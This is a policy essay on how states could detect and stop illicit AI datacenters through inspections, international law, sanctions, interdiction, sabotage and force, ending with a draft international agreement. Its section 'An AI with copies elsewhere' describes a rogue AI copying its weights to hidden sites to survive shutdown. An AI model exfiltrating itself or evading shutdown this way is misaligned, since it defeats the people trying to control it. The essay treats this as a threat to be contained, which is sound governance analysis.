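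Some important facts would stay hidden even from inspectors with full access. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The owner could train it, copy it and wipe the servers before inspectors arrived. The inspectors might find a front company's name on every contract and never learn who was behind it. They also couldn't rule out a second site, although network records might point to one.

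Even honest operators have secrets to protect. A hospital's data might be on the same machines as a suspect customer's, and an AI company wouldn't want a rival's engineers to see how it connects its chips. Arms inspections protect such secrets through "managed access", which lets the host cover screens and sensitive equipment or limit how many rooms inspectors enter, as long as it addresses their concerns in some other way. At a datacenter, the operator could turn off the screens while inspectors counted servers, and show them only the log entries for randomly chosen days. The host could also reject inspectors from a rival country.

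These precautions leave the inspectors less certain. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other side's weaknesses. Daley thinks better technology could make this worse. A better program for analysing chip logs is more likely to detect a hidden training run, but it can also reveal more of an honest developer's methods. The developer's government then has more reason to withhold the logs.

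### Why inspection rights go unused

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt or spying a government would tolerate, not a finding from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

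The value of an extra visit depends on the quality of the alarms. In the last section's example, one test flagged about 25 honest sites and had a 90% chance of flagging the illicit one. Three random visits to 26 flagged sites would find the illicit one about 10% of the time, and seven would find it about 24% of the time. With two independent tests, there would usually be only about two flagged sites, and three visits would cover them all. Governments that can't agree on the number of inspections might do better to improve their alarms, though Daley's warning about spying applies to alarms too.

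The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's declarations and routine inspections don't give it enough information. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste storage sites that North Korea hadn't declared. The agency demanded access to them in February 1993, and its board of governors supported the demand. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council urged it to comply but didn't force it to, and the inspectors never got into the two sites.

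Over the next three decades, the IAEA did not formally demand another special inspection from any country. It had an obvious opportunity in Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Syria allowed one visit in June 2008 and then refused further access for years. The agency kept requesting access in ordinary letters and eventually reported that the building had very likely been a reactor. It may have avoided making its strongest demand because North Korea had already defied it and Syria might do the same.

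The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives the host much less room to refuse. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. The United States accused Iran several times of breaking the convention but never requested a challenge inspection.

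Consider the likely result for the accuser. If there is a 39% chance that a site is illicit, and inspectors have an 80% chance of recognising an illicit site when they see one, the accuser succeeds only 31% of the time:

0.39 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31

The other 69% of the time, it has embarrassed itself, annoyed the host and perhaps revealed how it gathers intelligence. The host may also demand an inspection in return. Asking privately carries far less risk of these harms. The right to inspect could still deter some cheats even if no one uses it, but there is no good way to tell how many.

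The convention's deadlines would also be too slow for chips. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and up to 108 to let them inside. The host could therefore keep them out for 120 hours after the notice. If two people need half an hour to unplug and load a server, 20 pairs can clear 40 an hour:

2,500 ÷ 40 = 62.5 hours

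The owner could empty the building with more than two days to spare. The convention requires the host to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, but 960 servers could be gone by then. Satellites might photograph the trucks, and the owner would still have to explain an empty hall with a 36 MW power supply. A similar rule for datacenters should give the host hours rather than days to open the doors. Routine visits by a permanent inspectorate would also help, because they wouldn't imply an accusation.

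### What the law requires of a host

No treaty gives foreign inspectors a general right to enter AI datacenters, but under ordinary international law a host state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The leading case began in 1946, when two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, couldn't establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and hadn't warned the ships.

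The word "knowingly" matters because a datacenter's presence in a country doesn't prove that the government knows what the datacenter is doing. However, the court accepted circumstantial evidence, since the victim of an attack can't easily collect proof inside another state. A private diplomatic note has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because a host that has received the address and the evidence can no longer plausibly say that it didn't know.

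The host's duty also depends on what the site does. If it attacks foreign hospitals, the host probably has to take reasonable steps to stop it. If it only holds smuggled Nvidia chips, the host probably has no such duty, because other states don't have to enforce American export law. The law is less clear if the site is training a dangerous model but hasn't yet harmed anyone. Courts developed states' duty to prevent serious cross-border harm mainly in pollution disputes, and no court has applied it to the risk from an AI model.

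Even where the duty applies, a host has to make a reasonable effort but doesn't have to succeed. A poor country that sends its few police officers and asks for help may have done enough, while one with a capable cybercrime unit would have to do more.

A state can fail to stop a private operator without being responsible for everything the operator does. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but which courts often follow. An operator's acts count as the state's if the operator acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. They also count if the state later adopts them as its own, as Iran did in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

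The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it didn't treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the United States hadn't had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. By that standard, selling electricity to the example site, or even paying for its chips, would not make the host responsible for every attack from it. The host would be responsible for an attack on a particular bank if a minister had ordered it. There is little precedent for deciding whether the host would also be responsible if an AI system at the site then attacked a second bank that nobody had chosen.

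A state that has been wronged by another can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty on airline landing rights. Their purpose must be to make the other state comply. The injured state must first ask the other to stop and, except in an emergency, give notice and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate basic human rights, and they must end when the other state complies. If the accuser has misjudged the facts, its countermeasures are illegal. Acts that are unfriendly but legal, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips, don't need this justification.

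The injured state can't send its own inspectors without the host's permission. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. The International Court of Justice ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had broken the law first.

### Disagreements about cyberspace

Governments disagree about several of these rules when the site's main offence is hacking. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations, but it called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, treat it as a legal duty. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced that international law contains such a duty specifically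 for cyberspace. If Britain asked a host to close the site, the host could cite Britain's own position in reply.

Governments also differ over remote searches. In France's view, any unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems breaches its sovereignty if the intrusion is attributable to a state. Britain thinks that there is no separate rule of this kind, and that an intrusion is illegal only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention. If a foreign agency hacked the example site to read its customer list, French and British lawyers might disagree about whether it had broken international law.

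The biggest practical dispute for a coalition is which countries may respond to an attack. If the site attacked Estonian banks, France might want to help by taking its own countermeasures. Estonia said in 2019 that countries that were not directly injured could do this, and France said in the same year that they couldn't. The International Law Commission had left the question open. Some governments distrust countermeasures in cyberspace altogether. In 2017, when a UN expert group failed to agree on a report, Cuba publicly objected that they would give powerful states an excuse to punish weaker ones.

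### The American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and schedules the next exchange for November. The American fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses almost the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence" and schedules the exchange "by November". Neither passage mentions datacenters, other countries or inspections.

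The two governments had already discussed AI that month as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the talks before the summit, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who insisted that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the visit, China's foreign ministry took nearly the opposite view, saying it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

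The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) was more specific about the November exchange. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it wrote that the two sides needed to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. It said both governments would need to hear immediately about events such as an AI model escaping or getting out of control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the countries would compare how they test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

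A week later the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or how either side should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

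By early December neither government appeared to have published any result from the exchange or confirmed that it had taken place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. The clearest result in November came from the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement has no direct bearing on illicit datacenters. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

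The channel could still be useful if the example site, in a third country, started attacking banks in both China and the United States. An American official could send the times of the attacks and the network addresses they came from, and say that the American government was not behind them. Chinese officials could compare these details with their own banks' records, find out whether a Chinese company was running the site, and call the host government, which might listen to Beijing more readily than to Washington. This would be very useful in the first few hours, when each government might otherwise suspect the other. The channel would work better if the officials already knew one another, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular talks for that reason.

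The channel suits other cases less well. Bessent described it as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, which is different from accusing someone else. A building full of smuggled chips may never cause an incident. If the suspected site were in China, an American official could ask about it and the Chinese official could decline to answer. The published agreement neither requires a government to reply nor allows anyone to visit a datacenter.

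## Sanctions, interdiction and force against a host that refuses

Suppose the host of the example site has denied everything and kept inspectors out. Other governments can still punish the operator, block the site's supply of parts and money, cut its connections or, at the extreme, attack it. The milder measures are easy to justify in law but slow, while an attack takes effect within hours but could start a war.

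| Measure | Legal basis | Who must cooperate | Speed | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the operator | National sanctions law | Banks and suppliers | A day for assets within reach | A new company takes over |
| Cutting off parts and software | Export law | Chipmakers, resellers, repair firms | Years | Spares arrive through other countries |
| Secondary sanctions | National law, backed by access to the dollar | Foreign banks | Weeks or months | The host hardly uses foreign banks |
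| Refusing network connections | Contracts, telecoms law, UN sanctions | Carriers and satellite companies | Hours | Another carrier steps in |
| Stopping cargo | Customs law in port, the flag state's consent at sea | Ports, airlines, flag states | Hours, with a good tip | The chips have already arrived |
| Cyber disruption | Disputed | Sometimes nobody | Minutes, after months of preparation | The operator repairs the damage |
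| Physical attack | Self-defence or the UN Security Council | States that lend bases or airspace | Hours | Retaliation, or copies elsewhere |

### Listing the operator

Governments have recently sanctioned "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned one of them, Aeza Group of St Petersburg, in July 2025 (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). It used an executive order on foreign cyberattacks to freeze anything that Aeza, four of its managers and three related companies owned in the United States, and barred Americans from dealing with them. It can fine people who break the ban, even unknowingly.

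The freeze extends to any company in which listed people together own at least half, directly or indirectly. The Treasury applies this test one company at a time. If it listed the Shenzhen company from the earlier example, the freeze would also cover the Singapore start-up. The Shenzhen company's indirect share in the start-up is only 42%, but each company in the chain owns more than half of the next.

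Allies have joined in, though not always promptly. The United States, Britain and Australia listed the company Zservers in February 2025, and Britain also listed its UK front company, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). In November the same three countries listed Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Sanctions Imposed on Russian Cybercrime Service Providers for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2025). The EU did not list either until July 2026, when it adopted what Willkie (2026) describes as its first cyber sanctions imposed simultaneously with Britain's. In the intervening eight months, EU suppliers could deal with companies that their American competitors had to avoid.

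The operators adapted quickly. Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025) covers the listing of Hypercore, a front company that had let Aeza keep operating after July. In May 2025, news that the EU planned to list another host, Stark Industries, leaked nearly two weeks early, and Stark's network passed to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, before the listing, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The EU also did not list MIRhosting, the Dutch provider that connected Stark to the internet. Six months later, pro-Russian attackers used the WorkTitans and MIRhosting networks more than any others against Danish government bodies in an election week, according to data that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reviewed.

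Dutch investigators arrested the two men behind these companies in May 2026 and seized more than 800 servers. One of the men, Andrey Nesterenko, denies that the transfer was meant to evade sanctions. The seizure deprived the companies of the servers, which a year of sanctions had not done, but it was possible only because the servers were in the Netherlands.

The sanctions had no publicly visible effect on Russia's conduct. Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's owners, but that was for hosting an online drug market. Russia could evidently act against the company when it wanted to, so although the sanctions raised the operators' costs, they did not give the government enough reason to shut the operators down.

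The example site's owner would find it harder to evade sanctions than a hosting company, which can move its customers to other servers within two weeks. Renaming the company would leave the site's 20,000 chips in the same hall. The Treasury already lists ships by registration numbers that stay the same when a ship changes its name and flag. It could list a datacenter by its address and its servers' serial numbers, so that the sanctions would still apply under a new owner.

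### Parts, banks and blacklists

A ban on spare parts and software support sounds severe, but the machines would wear out slowly. In 2024 Meta described a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s in which faulty chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions. That is about 9% of the chips a year. If every fault at the example site were permanent and the owner could replace nothing, after three years it would still have:

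20,000 × 0.91³ ≈ 15,000 chips

The datacenter's owner would still find some spare parts despite a ban. Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines in 2022, but Reuters found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached those airlines in little more than a year. A ban on parts would limit the datacenter's growth more than its operation.

Financial pressure is a better option, because even a bank with no interest in the site may fear losing access to dollars. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who deal with the sanctioned party, even if no American is involved. After President Biden authorised them in December 2023 against banks that helped Russia's arms industry, Turkish banks began refusing Russian payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third early the next year.

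Freezing even a small sum can be enough to influence a government. In 2005 the United States accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The bank froze about $25 million of North Korean funds, and banks elsewhere began turning North Korean customers away. North Korea left the nuclear talks and tested a bomb in October 2006. It shut its main reactor in July 2007, after the United States had helped it get the money back, but later restarted its nuclear programme. The pressure helped change North Korea's conduct for a while, largely because the United States could help return the money.

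A whole country can also find itself on a blacklist. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring and a blacklist of those it considers most dangerous. It can't fine anybody. Banks read the lists and charge more, ask more questions or leave. An IMF working paper in 2021 found that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That can be compared with the $820 million penalty that would deter a purely commercial host:

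$820 million ÷ 0.076 ≈ $11 billion

A host with an economy larger than $11 billion would lose more than $820 million of investment inflows. Lost investment isn't the same as lost income, so the real threshold is higher, but many possible hosts have economies well above it.

The best precedent for a host that wants income is Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, which licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper. The FATF blacklisted it in 2000 and called for countermeasures in 2001. Nauru abolished the banks and came off the list in 2005. But North Korea and Iran have spent years on the blacklist without giving in, since they had already lost most of their foreign banking and had higher priorities. The FATF doesn't judge countries by the datacenters they host, so it would need a reason within its remit to blacklist a host, such as laundered payments for the chips.

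### What UN sanctions did to North Korea

The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, which is the strongest legal basis available short of force. It imposed them on North Korea after the country's 2006 nuclear test and repeatedly tightened them, banning coal exports in 2017 and capping fuel imports. Under these sanctions, North Korea's recorded exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, by South Korean estimates.

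North Korea kept its weapons and built more. It had tested six nuclear devices by 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. It also found other income, including the stolen cryptocurrency described earlier. Sanctions may have slowed the programme, though nobody knows by how much, but they didn't persuade the government to end it.

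A UN panel of experts used to document how ships and companies broke the sanctions on North Korea, under a mandate that needed renewing every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN no longer had a body to investigate violations. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement, which can publish evidence but doesn't speak for the UN.

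An illicit AI datacenter backed by a permanent member of the Security Council would have the same protection from the start, so the Council would probably never impose sanctions.

### Refusing connections and stopping cargo

A datacenter that serves outside customers or attacks foreign networks needs a network connection. Carriers' contracts usually let them cut off a customer. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, also lets a member state suspend international service if it notifies the other members. Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of communications among the sanctions the Security Council may order.

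Cutting off an operation's internet access can work within hours. In November 2008 two carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled much of the world's spam, and global spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight. Spam returned to its old level in about four months because the spammers had found other hosts. In October 2025 SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar.

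A hacking AI would be harder to starve. The example site could run 1,250 copies of a large model. Suppose each produces 10,000 short fragments of text a second, at five bytes each:

1,250 × 10,000 × 5 = 62.5 million bytes a second, or 500 megabits a second

A fast home broadband line or a handful of satellite terminals can carry the traffic the datacenter needs, so cutting 99% of its network capacity might still leave enough. The neighbouring state that controls the last cable may also be friendly with the host and unwilling to cut it. Disconnecting the whole country would hurt its hospitals and businesses, and it wouldn't stop a training run inside the building, which needs no outside connection.

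Intercepting the chips in transit is better, if somebody knows where they are. In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States let it go because the sale wasn't illegal. President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. More than 100 governments have since endorsed it, promising to use their existing laws to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. It has no treaty or headquarters and creates no new power to board ships. On the high seas a navy generally needs the consent of the state whose flag the ship flies, and the United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and several other states to get that consent faster.

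The initiative's most famous success came in October 2003, when Germany and Italy diverted the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Supporters credit the seizure, but Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, and some officials say the operation was separate from the initiative. The seizure probably helped by showing Libya how much Britain and the United States knew. North Korea, by contrast, kept trading in missiles.

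AI chips fit this model poorly. They aren't weapons, and many states have no law against carrying them. They also travel by air. A packed server with eight H100s weighs about 170 kg, so the example site's 2,500 servers weigh 425 tonnes in total and would fill five flights by a large freighter. A country can order a civil aircraft to land only while it is in that country's airspace, so a flight can avoid the order by going around. Cooperation from the airport where the servers change planes, such as Kuala Lumpur in the October seizure, is more useful than a naval fleet.

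### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments can also damage a site by hacking its computers. The United States and Israel reportedly used malicious software called Stuxnet against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. The software also spread beyond the plant and infected about 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran. A cyberattack on the example site's cooling might stop the site for only days or weeks, because modern chips shut themselves down before they overheat.

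*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on such attacks. It calls this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that when a state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals won't wait for it to succeed. The state could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals.

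Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that sabotage is much easier than defence. A rival can bribe an insider, steal the weights, corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and training runs are unpredictable enough to hide the cause. If that fails, it can openly attack the cooling or power, and finally bomb the building. Burying the largest datacenters would take three to five times as long as building them normally, and spies could still get in. They think a state that understands this won't start the race, and that this is already the default situation between the superpowers, with or without a treaty.

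Detection is the most obvious difficulty. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that states can't observe one another's progress reliably enough. A decisive advance might come from a better algorithm running on ordinary machines, which satellites would not detect. There may also be little time between the advance and its use. States might strike the wrong sites too. In the earlier example, two good tests gave 39% confidence that a site was illicit, and at that level about three strikes in five would hit a legitimate one.

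There is also no agreed point at which sabotage becomes justified. AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a missile launch to respond to. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, but companies are handing over that research bit by bit. A cautious rival might strike early, when the system is only a chatbot, or wait until it is too late.

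Force also risks escalation, since a nuclear power whose largest datacenter was destroyed might retaliate against other kinds of targets. Even quiet sabotage could start a crisis if the victim blamed the wrong country or mistook an accident, such as a burst pipe, for an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who have both worked at IAPS, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. One reason for doubt is that sabotage may only delay a project, whereas a nuclear exchange would end it.

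Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate several of these points. They propose that states spell out the ladder of escalation in advance, develop cyberattacks so that they don't need bombs, and put large datacenters far from cities. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. Inspections would help with detection and seem the most valuable part of the proposal. But the proposal doesn't produce an agreed threshold. It is also in tension with the claim that deterrence needs no lengthy negotiation, since diplomats spend years negotiating clear escalation ladders and inspections. Secret sabotage may also fail to deter, because a victim that blames faulty software learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

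Even if MAIM worked between the United States and China, it would apply only loosely to the example site. A site of that size is too small to be a bid for world dominance, and a small host can't threaten America's datacenters in the same way, so the deterrence wouldn't be mutual. That might make the American threat more credible. But Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to keep chips away from rogue regimes, because deterrence requires rational opponents. Their argument about burial also concerns the world's largest supercomputers, and a 26 MW site would be much easier to bury.

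### When force would be lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. If the host hasn't consented to an operation on its soil, there are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes it, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A treaty on AI could authorise milder measures in advance, as MIRI's draft does with its "protective actions", but Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

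Holding smuggled chips, renting them to a barred customer and exceeding a limit on training are plainly not armed attacks. Hacking might qualify if its effects resembled those of bombing. An AI system that shut down hospitals and killed patients would give the targeted state a serious case for self-defence, while one that stole from banks probably would not. Any forceful response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. If cutting the site's power cable would stop the attack, destroying the building would be hard to justify.

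The question is harder when the attacker is a private operator or an AI and the host didn't order the attack. The United States and some allies say that a victim may use force on the host's territory if the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. By 2016 the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks had counted about ten states that explicitly supported the doctrine. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that object, because the UN Charter doesn't include this test and a powerful state could declare almost any weak neighbour "unable". In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence in Congo because the rebels' attacks weren't attributable to the Congolese government. The court didn't decide whether large-scale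 attacks by such groups could ever justify force.

Supporters reply that a victim can't be expected to absorb attacks indefinitely because the host refuses to act. That argument carries some weight when people are dying, but much less when the site is only training a dangerous model, because there has been no attack yet. Israel made the preventive argument when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then continued its nuclear work in secret and expanded the staff from about 400 to 7,000. A datacenter owner who survived a strike would have similar reasons to disperse any replacement chips.

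Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict also protects civilian buildings. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a datacenter becomes a lawful target only if its use, or planned use, contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must presume the site is civilian. Under this test, a site that rents smuggled chips to drug companies is not a lawful target.

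If a hospital and a military hacking unit keep servers in the same datacenter, American and Israeli lawyers treat the whole building as a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to also count the damage to the hospital's servers, and to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if that would achieve the same military aim.

### Datacenters in the 2026 war on Iran

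The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February gave the first real evidence of what a physical attack does to large commercial datacenters. The day after it began, Iranian Shahed drones hit the two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates mentioned earlier, and another drone landed close enough to damage the site in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial datacenters in a military operation. Just Security cautions that the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else.

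Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which are no use against drones. The disruption was local at first, though some people in the UAE couldn't use banking and delivery apps. Iran attacked the Bahrain sites again in March and April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "destroyed" Amazon's centre in Bahrain (*China Daily*, 2026, "Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain").

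The damage did prove lasting, although that claim had sounded like propaganda. On 15 September Amazon said that it couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. A zone is one or more datacenters, separated from other zones so that a single accident won't disable them all. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and went beyond what this design could withstand. Most customers had still resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

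Datacenters in Iran were also hit, though the evidence is weaker. The opposition outlet Iran International reported in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) that a missile destroyed a building of the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's datacenter and reported an apparent cyberattack on the bank the day before. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two datacenters in the city.

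Iran's attacks show that a few cheap drones can put a very expensive datacenter out of action for more than six months. The example site would be at least as fragile, with a single hall, one power connection and no second zone. But Iran wasn't trying to make the UAE close an illicit site, and there is no public evidence that the Amazon sites served any military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Iran wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defences. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment, and by September the UAE was considering underground datacenters, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The attacks therefore provide very little evidence about whether bombing would change a host's mind.

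### An AI with copies elsewhere

Amazon's customers survived because their data was in more than one place. A rogue AI could do the same. A model of one terabyte takes little time to send over a 10-gigabit connection:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Every step in this section except a surprise attack gives the host some warning, which it could use to copy a model's weights elsewhere. A sanctions listing that leaks early could give it two weeks. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that once malicious actors or the public have a powerful model's weights, stopping its use becomes very difficult. They would rather prevent people from training such a model.

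Imagine that the AI at the example site has already put copies in ten other places, each with 16 rented chips. If officials have an 80% chance of finding and closing each one, and the outcomes are independent, their chance of closing all ten is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

If an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten sites, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. Any copy of the AI that survives can start again if it can buy or steal more chips.

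Closing the main site would still greatly weaken the AI. The ten hiding places have 160 chips in total, so the AI would lose more than 99% of its computing power and run ten copies instead of 1,250. An attack that needed hundreds of copies would stop or slow down, and cloud companies would have time to look for the remaining copies. That time would depend on how quickly those copies could get more chips, which nobody can estimate well.

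Officers who enter an illicit datacenter can isolate the machines, keep the power on and read the network logs, which may show where copies of the AI went. A missile would destroy the chips and probably the logs. Officers should try to enter every known site at once. Foreign governments would need help from the host state, or at least from a few of its officials, to do this, even long after they had given up on persuading it.

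## Writing an international agreement that reaches states outside it

A host state can reasonably object to foreign officers entering a datacenter that breaks none of its laws. Members of an international agreement would have promised in advance to declare such sites and open them to inspection, but a government that wants to shelter an illicit site has little reason to sign. The drafters must therefore decide how members will treat states that do not sign, as well as what the agreement forbids, how large a site must be before its owner has to declare it, who inspects it and who decides whether someone has cheated.

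The fullest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Beyond stopping smugglers, MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which may take decades. The team calls the agreement's numerical limits guesses and accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

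### The limits, applied to the example site

The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over the code, give officials supervised access to the data, use only methods on an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model is limited to 10^23 operations, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and anyone can download some of them.

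At 40% utilisation, the example site performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second. The table compares the site with a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest an owner could keep without declaring it.

| Limit in the draft | Example site | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22: permission needed | 21 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^23: ban on further training of an existing model | 3.5 hours | 6 months |
| 10^24: ban on training a new model | 35 hours | 5 years |

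MIRI assumes faster, less precise arithmetic, which divides all these times by about two and a half. Either way, the example site could break the ban within a weekend.

The owner could still keep the datacenter open and use its chips to run existing models, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were doing nothing else. If inspectors couldn't confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off. MIRI considered having chips destroyed instead, which would give other countries more warning, because a country that broke the agreement would need years to build new ones. It decided that the benefits of running today's models outweighed the loss of warning time.

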